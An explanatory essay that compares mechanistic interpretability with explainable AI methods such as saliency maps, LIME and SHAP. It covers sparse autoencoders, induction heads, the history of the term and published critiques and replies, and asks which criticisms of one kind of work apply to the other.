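# Mechanistic interpretability classed as explainable AI: which criticisms carry over

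## What are explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The field is broad, but the name usually refers to methods that explain single predictions, such as why a model flagged a particular patient as likely to have the flu. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the internal computations by which a trained neural network produces its behaviour. Reviewers often treat it as a branch of XAI. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), for example, calls it a distinctive research programme within that field. Critics have said that XAI methods give explanations that do not match what the model computes, or that do not help the people who read them. Classing mechanistic interpretability as XAI invites the same criticisms of it. Whether a given criticism also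 applies to mechanistic interpretability depends on what each kind of work produces and what researchers claim for it.

### Inputs, weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. For a language model, the text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is represented by its own list of numbers. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which later units take as input. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit the training data. After that the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input.

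A unit with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 2 and −1 has an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the first input rises by a tiny amount, the activation rises by twice that amount. This rate of change, 2, is the gradient of the activation with respect to the first input. The chain rule of calculus extends this calculation through any number of layers, so one backward pass through a network gives the gradient of an output with respect to every input.

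Anyone who has the network's files can read all of these numbers, but a large model has billions of weights, and none of them is labelled with what it does. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

### What explainable AI usually delivers

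The typical product is a feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for its importance to the output. When the input is an image, the scores can lie over it as a heat map, and the result is a saliency map. The gradient version goes back to Simonyan and colleagues, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Let S be the network's score for the class "dog" and xᵢ the value of pixel i. The saliency of that pixel is the size of

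sᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

The map is brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the dog score most. It measures sensitivity, not total contribution. In the two-input unit above, the gradient for the first input is 2 whether that input is 3 or 300. Raw maps like this also tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents Grad-CAM as an alternative. Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to an inner layer of the network, typically the last convolutional one, and returns a coarser map.

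Two other methods need no gradients and can treat the model as a black box. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, for instance a text with some of its words deleted, and records the model's prediction for each. LIME then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation.

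*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between a model's prediction for an input and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the parts of the input. Each part's share is the change in the expected prediction when that part becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could become known.

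The two methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all explain a prediction by a sum,

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

where each zᵢ is 1 if part i of the input is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the score of that part, and φ₀ is a starting value. They also proved that only one set of scores meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's actual prediction, an absent part must score zero, and a part's score must not fall when the model changes so that the part contributes more. The proof takes for granted some fixed way of representing an absent part, and that is a choice the user has to make.

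Ribeiro and colleagues intended their explanations for people deciding whether to rely on a model, such as a doctor. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this with what she already knows. They also explained the predictions of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, and finding it did not require examining the classifier's internals.

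### What mechanistic interpretability usually delivers

Sharkey and colleagues say that most attribution methods aim to explain why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how a model solves a general class of problems. What they call reverse engineering has three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. If the test fails, the researcher improves the hypothesis or splits the network differently.

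Mechanistic interpretability usually produces a labelled feature, a circuit, or a tested claim about what a single component does. A labelled feature is an internal pattern with a short description attached, such as "the colour blue", and a circuit is a set of connected components inside the network said to carry out a particular task. Testing a claim about a component normally means interfering with the network, for example by deleting the component or by activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and makes causal claims supported by interventions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also include methods that only observe the model.

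The word "feature" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the attribution literature it means a part of the input, such as a pixel or a symptom, while in mechanistic work it means something inside the network that corresponds to a concept. An attribution for a blood test might score the patient's age, whereas a mechanistic study would test whether some pattern of activations represents the concept "elderly patient".

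### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit is an obvious place to look for such a pattern, and sometimes a unit responds to one recognisable thing. More often it responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units can arise in other ways. If it is roughly right, researchers should look for a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across many units.

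A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-scale network that learns such directions from examples. Its input is h, the list of activations at one place in the model under study, collected over a large body of text. It rewrites each h as a weighted sum of a few learned directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction, a list of numbers as long as h. Each zᵢ is zero or positive and gives the strength of dᵢ for a given input. The number of directions n is usually several times the length of h, but for any one input nearly all the z's are zero. The autoencoder has an encoder layer, which computes the z's from h, and a decoder layer, which stores the directions and adds them up, weighted by the z's. In practice both layers also have constant terms. The units whose values are the z's are called latents. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers prefer this word to "feature",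 because "feature" already refers to too many things.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the collected activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The first term, the squared distance between h and ĥ, penalizes inaccuracy. The second term penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

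An invented example shows what the second term does. Let h = (3, 4), and let the autoencoder have three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. The z's sum to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the solution with a single active latent. The penalty also makes that latent smaller than it should be. With λ = 1, the lowest loss for the third direction alone is at z = 4.5 instead of 5, because the smaller z reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. This shrinkage is a known fault of the standard design, and one remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input.

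The penalty sums the latents' strengths instead of counting the active latents. A count would express the aim more directly, but it does not respond to small changes, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Standard training also fixes the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the z's and lengthening the directions, without using fewer latents.

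At this point the latents are numbered but unlabeled. To label one, a researcher or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes down what they seem to share. The label is a hypothesis, and the latents themselves only approximately reconstruct the activations. To see how much the approximation loses, researchers can run the original model on the reconstructed activations. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million latents, and Sharkey and colleagues report that the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The latents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text tend to lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one.

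### One prompt, explained both ways

Suppose a language model receives the tokens A B A B, where A and B can be any tokens, and scores A highest as the next token.

A feature attribution returns four scores, one per token. An idealised model might score A at 1 when the second, third and fourth tokens are in place, and at 0 when a random token replaces any of them. SHAP adds the tokens one at a time, in every possible order. The score rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of those three tokens is added, and each of them is last in a third of the orders. The attribution is therefore 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓. A real model would give less tidy numbers, but they would still indicate which tokens mattered.

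The four attribution scores for A B A B are correct, but they would be exactly the same for a model that had memorised the fixed phrase "after B A B comes A" and a model that applies a general rule for repeating patterns. Anyone could tell the two models apart by testing them on the same pattern with fresh tokens, X Y X Y, which again needs no access to the internals.

The mechanistic explanation of this behaviour is the induction head. Most current language models are transformers, in which attention heads move information between positions. At each position, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings in information from those with high weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two such heads in different layers. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the next position,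 so the third position, which holds A, also carries the information that B came just before. The later head is the induction head itself. At the fourth position, where the current token is B, it matches that B against positions whose preceding token was B. It therefore puts a high weight on the third position and copies the A from there, which raises the model's score for A.

An induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the current position and the one it copies from initially share no information, so a single layer has nothing to match. Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

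Unlike the attribution, this account predicts that the rule should work for any A and B. Researchers test this on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a common measure, the induction score. A head's score is the average weight it puts, from each token in the second copy of the sequence, on the token that came next in the first copy.

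Olsson and colleagues also made a broader proposal, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more of a text. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one attention head. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was mainly correlational. The broader claim is therefore much less well established than the narrow one about copying.

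In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later found a second type of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts and operates alongside the type that copies token by token. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The token-level heads remained essential for copying meaningless tokens such as A and B, which have no paraphrase. A correct account of one circuit can therefore leave out another that contributes to similar behaviour.

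### The two kinds of work side by side

| | Explainable AI in common use | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| **Object explained** | One prediction of a trained model | A component, or a behaviour across many inputs |
| **Typical user** | Someone who must act on the prediction, or a practitioner checking a model | A researcher with access to the network's weights and activations |
| **Typical claim** | "Headache counted towards the prediction of flu" | "This head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it" |

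Many methods don't fit neatly into either column. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. It shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can also use the mathematics of a saliency map to search for a circuit, by computing gradient attributions for attention heads or latents instead of pixels or tokens.

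## How did mechanistic interpretability come to be filed under explainable AI?

Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from saliency maps. He gave this account in two social media posts, which *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reproduces in its references. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague whom saliency maps had put off the whole subject told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such sceptics to see that his work was different and give it a second look. When he started an interpretability team at OpenAI, he used the new term to describe its goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms.

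The posts were written several years after the events they describe, but they fit what else is known about the period. In 2020 a large share of machine learning research dealt with images, and the dominant way to interpret an image classifier was a saliency map computed from gradients. Several papers had already questioned whether such maps were reliable. The new term first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020 in the online journal *Distill*. The first explicit definition followed in 2021, after some of those researchers had moved to Anthropic. It compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

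Olah changed only the adjective, so the new name still contained "interpretability", the word his colleague had dismissed. Anyone who knew only that word would naturally take mechanistic interpretability for another variety of it. Readers could use the name to tell the two kinds of work apart only as long as "mechanistic" had a definite meaning.

### Four uses of "mechanistic"

The word "mechanistic" did not keep a single meaning for long. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of it in interpretability research, two technical and two cultural. The right-hand column below shows how each use applies to the method that Olah wanted to exclude.

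| Use | What counts as mechanistic | Does a saliency map over pixels count? |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow technical** | Work that finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations | No |
| **Broad technical** | Any work that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations | Usually not, though Grad-CAM, which uses an inner layer, is a borderline case |
| **Narrow cultural** | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community | Yes, if a member of that community made it |
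| **Broad cultural** | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models | Yes |

The narrow technical use of the term requires both causal evidence and an examination of the model's internals. It excludes studies that only compare inputs with outputs or only observe which activations accompany which inputs. The account of the induction head qualifies. Some researchers want a stricter rule, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. To meet that rule, the induction head account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns the retrieved token into a prediction. Few researchers have adopted the stricter rule.

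The comparison with reverse engineering helped broaden the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability". The comparison describes a goal but leaves the choice of methods open. Reverse engineering a network requires first inspecting its parts, and many researchers came to count inspection alone as mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka follow this broad technical use when they classify purely observational methods as mechanistic.

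The cultural uses of the term have a different origin. In 2021 the Circuits researchers turned from image classifiers to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of such models since about 2016. They had examined single neurons and attention heads, used probes, and run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. They had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps from computer vision. Circuit analysis had been a sharp break from the usual practice in image research, but it largely continued existing work on language models, so the term "mechanistic interpretability" no longer distinguished it from what other researchers in the field were doing.

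The newcomers did differ in background. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they had become convinced that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers instead of in academic journals and conferences. Some of the resulting classifications are hard to defend on technical grounds. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, listed activation patching as a mechanistic method but classed the paper he credited for it as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the method to two earlier papers from 2020.

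The community attracted students and grants, and NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic too. This led to the broadest use of the word, which covers almost any interpretability research. Even gradient-based attribution has returned as a tool in mechanistic work. Olah now regards the term as covering various things besides what he originally meant.

Saphra and Wiegreffe tell this history from the perspective of the older NLP community, in which both had published, and some of their evidence for friction between the two groups comes from social media posts. Their account of motives and conduct is therefore open to dispute. The drift in meaning is easier to verify because published definitions record it.

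### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

The term "interpretability" was no more precise than "mechanistic". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton argued that it refers to several different things, and his subtitle calls the concept "both important and slippery". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt Lipton's distinction between two ways of getting an explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some models are interpretable by design, such as a small decision tree that a person can read from top to bottom. For other models, researchers use post-hoc methods, which produce an explanation after training.

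The word "interpretability" can describe either a property of a model or a line of research on models that lack that property, and the two are easy to confuse. Researchers who find a circuit in a large language model have done interpretability research, but they have not made the model interpretable in the way that a small decision tree is.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed reserving "interpretation" for models designed to be understood and using "explanation" for black boxes. Mechanistic interpretability deals almost entirely with networks that nobody designed to be understood, so under her definitions it would count as explanation, as saliency maps do, and the name Olah chose for it would be wrong. Machine learning researchers did not keep to her distinction. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they dropped it when they rejected her argument against explaining black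 boxes.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) notes that the machine learning literature often uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and initially does the same. Rabiza starts from a common definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". An explanation is then one way for the observer to reach that understanding. Under this convention, mechanistic interpretability is automatically mechanistic explainability, and a writer can move from one term to the other without noticing the step.

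Mechanistic interpretability is now routinely classed as explainable AI. One encyclopedia entry describes it as a subfield of explainable AI, and also notes that Olah coined the term to contrast his work with the usual methods of interpretable AI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's review uses the same classification, as does the title of Rabiza's chapter. These authors describe the differences between a circuit and a heat map at length, and some of them have a considered reason for the classification.

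### The case for placing it inside explainable AI

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook make the most developed argument for classing mechanistic interpretability as explainable AI, in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They define a system as opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for their purposes. The goal of explainable AI is to reduce opacity, and any information that does so can serve as an explanation. A newly discovered circuit reduces opacity for a researcher. Mechanistic interpretability therefore belongs to explainable AI because of its aim, whatever its methods.

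Kästner and Crook complain that explainable AI has pursued this aim too narrowly. Under its usual approach, which they call "divide and conquer", researchers develop many separate methods, identify situations in which someone needs an explanation, and match a method to each. Kästner and Crook think this often works. They credit LIME with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better, and they praise counterfactual explanations, which show what changes to the input would have led to a different decision, for example on a loan. But none of these methods shows how a trained system works as a whole, and adding more of them does not help much if the results remain unconnected.

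They illustrate the problem with CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could correctly highlight the label, but it would not explain why the model relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers examining the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which make the mistake easy to understand and similar mistakes easy to predict. Someone who thought of putting labels on fruit could have discovered the error without looking inside the network, but knowing about the neurons gives a reason to try it.

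Kästner and Crook connect this with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The overseer must "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, watch for unexpected performance, and be able to intervene. Kästner and Crook argue that knowing how the system is organised internally is crucial to meeting these requirements, which gives them a practical reason to want mechanistic work recognised as part of explainable AI. If regulators and theorists survey only methods that explain single predictions, they may conclude that nothing better is available.

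Their main case study is the work of Olah's team on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team wanted to know how it detects curves, and proceeded in several stages:

- They used feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, to get an idea of what each neuron in the first five convolutional layers responds to. They then sorted these neurons into families, such as detectors of lines, curves or colour contrasts.
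- Starting from the curve detectors, they followed the weights back to the input. Simple edge filters fed into detectors of lines and early curves, and these fed into the curve detectors. The whole circuit involves about 50,000 parameters.
- They considered a rival hypothesis, that the neurons respond to a limited set of curved objects and not to curves in general. Artificial images showed that the neurons respond to a curve regardless of its colour or of whether the shape is filled in.
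- One of the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the team's account of the circuit. Shown the same images, the handmade detectors responded very much like the trained ones.

The last stage is a demanding test, because a handmade circuit would probably have behaved differently if the account had been badly wrong. But it concerns only one function in the early layers of one image classifier. Kästner and Crook want explanations of whole systems, so for their purpose the case is, as they say, a proof of principle. They also concede that mechanistic research takes far more time, money and skill than applying a ready-made method, and that it may be justified only where the stakes are high. They expect traditional explainable AI to remain useful wherever someone needs an answer to a limited question, and they do not want to replace it.

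They argue that mechanistic interpretability differs from the rest of explainable AI in how researchers coordinate methods, revise hypotheses and rule out alternatives, not in the methods themselves. Feature visualisation, for instance, is also an established method of explainable AI, and by itself it does not show what role a part plays in the network. This matters for the criticisms because, if the two kinds of research share tools, a fault in a tool can affect both, and researchers have to compensate for it in how they coordinate their methods.

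Rabiza reaches a similar position from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, where explaining something often means identifying its mechanism. Scientists divide a system into parts and operations (decomposition), work out which part performs which operation (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check their account (recomposition). Rabiza finds this pattern in the curve-detector study, and decomposition and localisation in Anthropic's work on language models. In one study, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features. A person who rated samples of both without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret.

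Saliency maps have a supporting role in this scheme, which is very different from Olah's original purpose. Rabiza writes that they cannot provide a complete mechanistic explanation but can help researchers find candidate components, whose role other tests must then confirm.

Classing mechanistic interpretability as explainable AI also widens the audience it has to serve. Explainable AI is supposed to serve everyone who has to deal with a system, including people with no technical training. Rabiza suggests that a mechanism can be described at several levels, so that developers get the details and other users get a simplified overview, but says that this needs testing with actual users. Researchers who offer their results as explainable AI take on part of the obligation to serve lay readers, which they would not have if they only wanted to find out how a network computes something.

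### A definition by four properties

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more interested in the boundary of mechanistic interpretability. They acknowledge the cultural uses of "mechanistic" but use a technical definition, under which an explanation of a neural network is mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation is about the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that may also include rules for choosing each token, a search tool or several models working together. An explanation of the chatbot's behaviour in terms of those additions is not model-level.

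An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, not just useful fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining why a pen fell off a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes causes and effects in order, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a process step by step, without gaps. For example, a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate more strongly and move further apart. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" does not qualify, since it only cites a law. Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if evidence could show it to be wrong.

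LIME fails this definition. Its claims can be tested, but the linear model it fits to a network's predictions contains none of the steps the network took to reach them. A paper from the mechanistic interpretability community also fails if it reports only a correlation, so the definition rules out the cultural uses of the term. Read strictly, the ban on gaps would also exclude much published mechanistic work, including the account of the induction head. The definition describes what the field is aiming for better than it describes everything the field has produced.

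Ayonrinde and Jaburi present mechanistic interpretability as a third variety, alongside interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. They describe post-hoc methods as constructing explanations that correlate with a model's behaviour but may be no more than plausible stories. Mechanistic research instead tries to extract an explanation that is already there, because the computations of a network that has learned to generalise contain the reasons for its outputs.

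If "post-hoc" only means "after training", circuit analysis is as post-hoc as LIME. The third variety is separate only if one accepts that the network contains a definite explanation and that researchers can tell when they have found it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the first of these claims by adapting an argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make successful new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Neural networks also succeed on data they have never seen, so their internal representations probably correspond to something real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to the researcher's account of the network. If the account correctly predicts the network's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm the representations involved, it is probably close to the explanation inside the network. They admit that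 the statistical tests used in practice may be much too weak to support this conclusion. The argument also applies only to accounts that predict the activations layer by layer, and they acknowledge that some mechanistic explanations do this much less well than others.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that their boundary does not separate good work from poor work. For example, reading the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes down falls outside it but may be very useful.

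### From a shared label to shared faults

The two positions are compatible because Kästner and Crook classify a field by its aim, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify explanations by their content. A circuit can belong to explainable AI by its aim and still differ from a saliency map in its content. The reviewers and reference works are right to count mechanistic interpretability as part of explainable AI if the term is defined broadly. Most mechanistic work falls outside the narrow definition, which covers only methods that explain single predictions.

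Neither answer determines which criticisms apply. Olah's colleague judged all interpretability by the failures of saliency maps, and Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott likewise count those failures against mechanistic work in an essay. Methods with the same aim can fail for different reasons, so a shared aim doesn't justify that inference. For example, a heat map of the labelled apple can only show a region of the image, a limitation that doesn't apply to a claim about neurons that respond to both images and text, though such a claim may have others.

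Feature visualisation leaves researchers much freedom in how they produce and read the images, and Kästner and Crook warn that people who rely on it too heavily may find what they expected to find. This danger is the same whether the work is called explainable AI or mechanistic interpretability. Olah's team reduced it by testing their curve detectors on new images and by building a copy of them by hand.

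## When does a criticism of saliency maps count against mechanistic interpretability?

A criticism of one method applies to another if its premises are also true of that method. Critics often don't check this. They list disappointing results, some from saliency maps and some from research on the internals of networks, and draw a single conclusion from them all. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give such a list in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

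Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability. They were responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for more work on it and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They argue that AI models are complex systems, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may leave out too much. The rest of their case is a list of five lines of research that, in their view, caused excitement and then failed to last.

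### The five entries

Hendrycks and Hiscott date feature visualisation to 2015 and grant that some early results looked promising, as individual neurons seemed to respond to things such as whiskers. But many neurons are polysemantic, so no single description covers them. Generated images that aren't hand-picked are also often abstract and hard to match to any human concept. AI Frontiers, the online magazine that published the essay, illustrates this entry with a figure from a paper whose title is a further criticism, that natural images explain a network's activations better than generated ones do.

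Researchers in the field already knew that single neurons were hard to interpret. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, notes that Olah was stressing the difficulty in 2018, and describes it as the crisis that ended the "first wave" of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders in response. This criticism therefore counts heavily against reading a network one neuron at a time, but less against the methods that replaced it.

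The saliency map entry is based on the single finding that some saliency methods return almost the same map after a researcher sets layers of the network to random values.

The third entry is the BERT interpretability illusion, named after an early language model from Google. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the researchers found a compelling pattern, but in a different dataset the same neuron responded most strongly to entirely different kinds of sentences.

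To see how such an illusion can arise, suppose a neuron responds to any short sentence that contains a number. The sentences that activate it most strongly may all be final scores in a collection of sports reports, and oven temperatures in a collection of recipes. A researcher who had only the sports reports would label the neuron "match results", and all the top sentences would support that label. Reading more of the top sentences from the sports reports would not reveal the mistake.

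The fourth entry is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. After months of intensive work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in a specific task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the components performed less well, which suggests that other parts of the model were also involved. This raises two separate complaints, that the analysis is laborious and that it is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues concede both in general terms. A mechanistic analysis may capture a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, not a whole answer.

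The last entry is sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline when DeepMind researchers used them to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that the method may struggle because some concepts are spread too widely across the network, or because the network may not work with a neat set of human concepts at all. The two versions of their essay report DeepMind's reaction differently. According to the opening of the newsletter version, DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, but the opening on the AI Frontiers website mentions only sparse autoencoders. The website's wording supports a much narrower conclusion, since a laboratory can give up on one method and keep working on the problem.

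### What is left without saliency maps

How many of these entries count as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition of the term. The narrow technical definition requires causal evidence about a network's internals, while the broad technical definition includes any description of them.

| Entry | Narrow technical use | Broad technical use |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Not by itself: the image shows what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does for the network | Yes |
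| Saliency maps | No: they score parts of the input | Usually not |
| BERT illusion | No: the researchers observed activations without intervening | Yes |
| Chinchilla study | Yes: it is a circuit analysis | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Only where researchers also test the latents by intervening | Yes |

If "mechanistic interpretability" is used in its broad technical sense, four of the five entries remain. In the narrow sense, the Chinchilla study and some of the work on sparse autoencoders remain. These few entries concern the methods closest to current practice, so a defender cannot dismiss them as failures of a different kind of research.

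The findings also show different kinds of failure. The saliency result suggests that a map can look informative but depend very little on what the network learned. The Chinchilla result suggests that researchers found only part of a mechanism. The result on harmful intent shows that a method performed worse on a particular task than one that takes less compute. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns as "roughly nonexistent", which treats these three failures as the same result.

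They could reply that they use the word in its broadest, cultural sense, which covers nearly all interpretability research. Some of their wording fits this. They say that mechanistic interpretability has been going on for over a decade, which is longer than the name has existed, and they judge the returns from "interpretability" without the adjective. Some insiders use the word just as broadly. Sharkey dates the first wave from about 2012 and cites the 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues that introduced gradient saliency maps. But that paper also generated images to maximise a class score, and Sharkey cites it beside work on visualising hidden features, so he may have had those images in mind.

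The broadest use of the term brings in successes as well as failures. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts lists several successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He credits Zeiler and Fergus with using a new attribution method in 2013 to find an image classifier that was then the best available. Critics who count saliency maps against mechanistic interpretability should also credit it with this result, which defenders who disown saliency maps cannot claim. Potts also says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and this example counts even under the narrow use. If he is right, the field has produced some returns, though one improved design is weak evidence about whether it deserves its budget.

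A broad definition also makes it difficult to exclude representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead. Researchers using it look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This involves both examining the model's internals and intervening on them, so it can meet the two criteria that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic work. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead distinguish neurons and circuits from patterns across many neurons. But the direction that a sparse autoencoder learns is also a pattern across many neurons, and a saliency map over pixels describes neither a neuron nor a circuit. None of these boundaries puts saliency maps inside mechanistic interpretability and representation engineering outside it.

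None of this weakens their other arguments. The arguments from complexity and compression do not depend on saliency maps. Neither does the observation that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which the essay gives as a reason to study a network's organisation before its individual parts. A reader persuaded by these points can accept the essay's conclusion without relying on the historical record.

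### The replies

The published replies concentrate on those other arguments and on sparse autoencoders. *SAE vs. RepE*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is no need to choose between sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. It cites experiments in which Anthropic changed a model's behaviour by fixing or amplifying particular features. In one, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of another place.

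A commenter on the post pointed out that the researchers replaced Texas with China by multiplying the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. The commenter argued that setting the Texas features to zero should have been enough if the features had separated the two concepts cleanly. The experiment shows that the features influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence that each feature corresponds to one concept. The commenter also admired the original paper and thought it did not overclaim.

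A researcher commenting on the newsletter reported a result that blurs the distinction between the two approaches. The researcher's team found that 13 of 15 features at one layer of a 3-billion-parameter language model had almost no effect on predictions when removed. But when the team grouped features that tend to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is the researcher's own summary of work on one small model. If the result holds more generally, some of the disappointment with sparse autoencoders comes from reading their latents one at a time.

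Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise mechanistic interpretability as reductionist, comparing it to predicting the weather by following every molecule. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a mechanism can exist at any level of organisation. For example, a neuron's firing is a single activity in an explanation of a brain circuit, but it has its own explanation in terms of ion channels. Biologists choose the level that suits their question and do not treat the ion channels as more real. An explanation of a language model in terms of large groups of components could therefore be as mechanistic as one in terms of single neurons.

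This answers the charge as an objection to the idea of mechanistic explanation. It doesn't settle the harder part of the essay's challenge, which is whether researchers can find a level at which a large model has an explanation that is both short and accurate.

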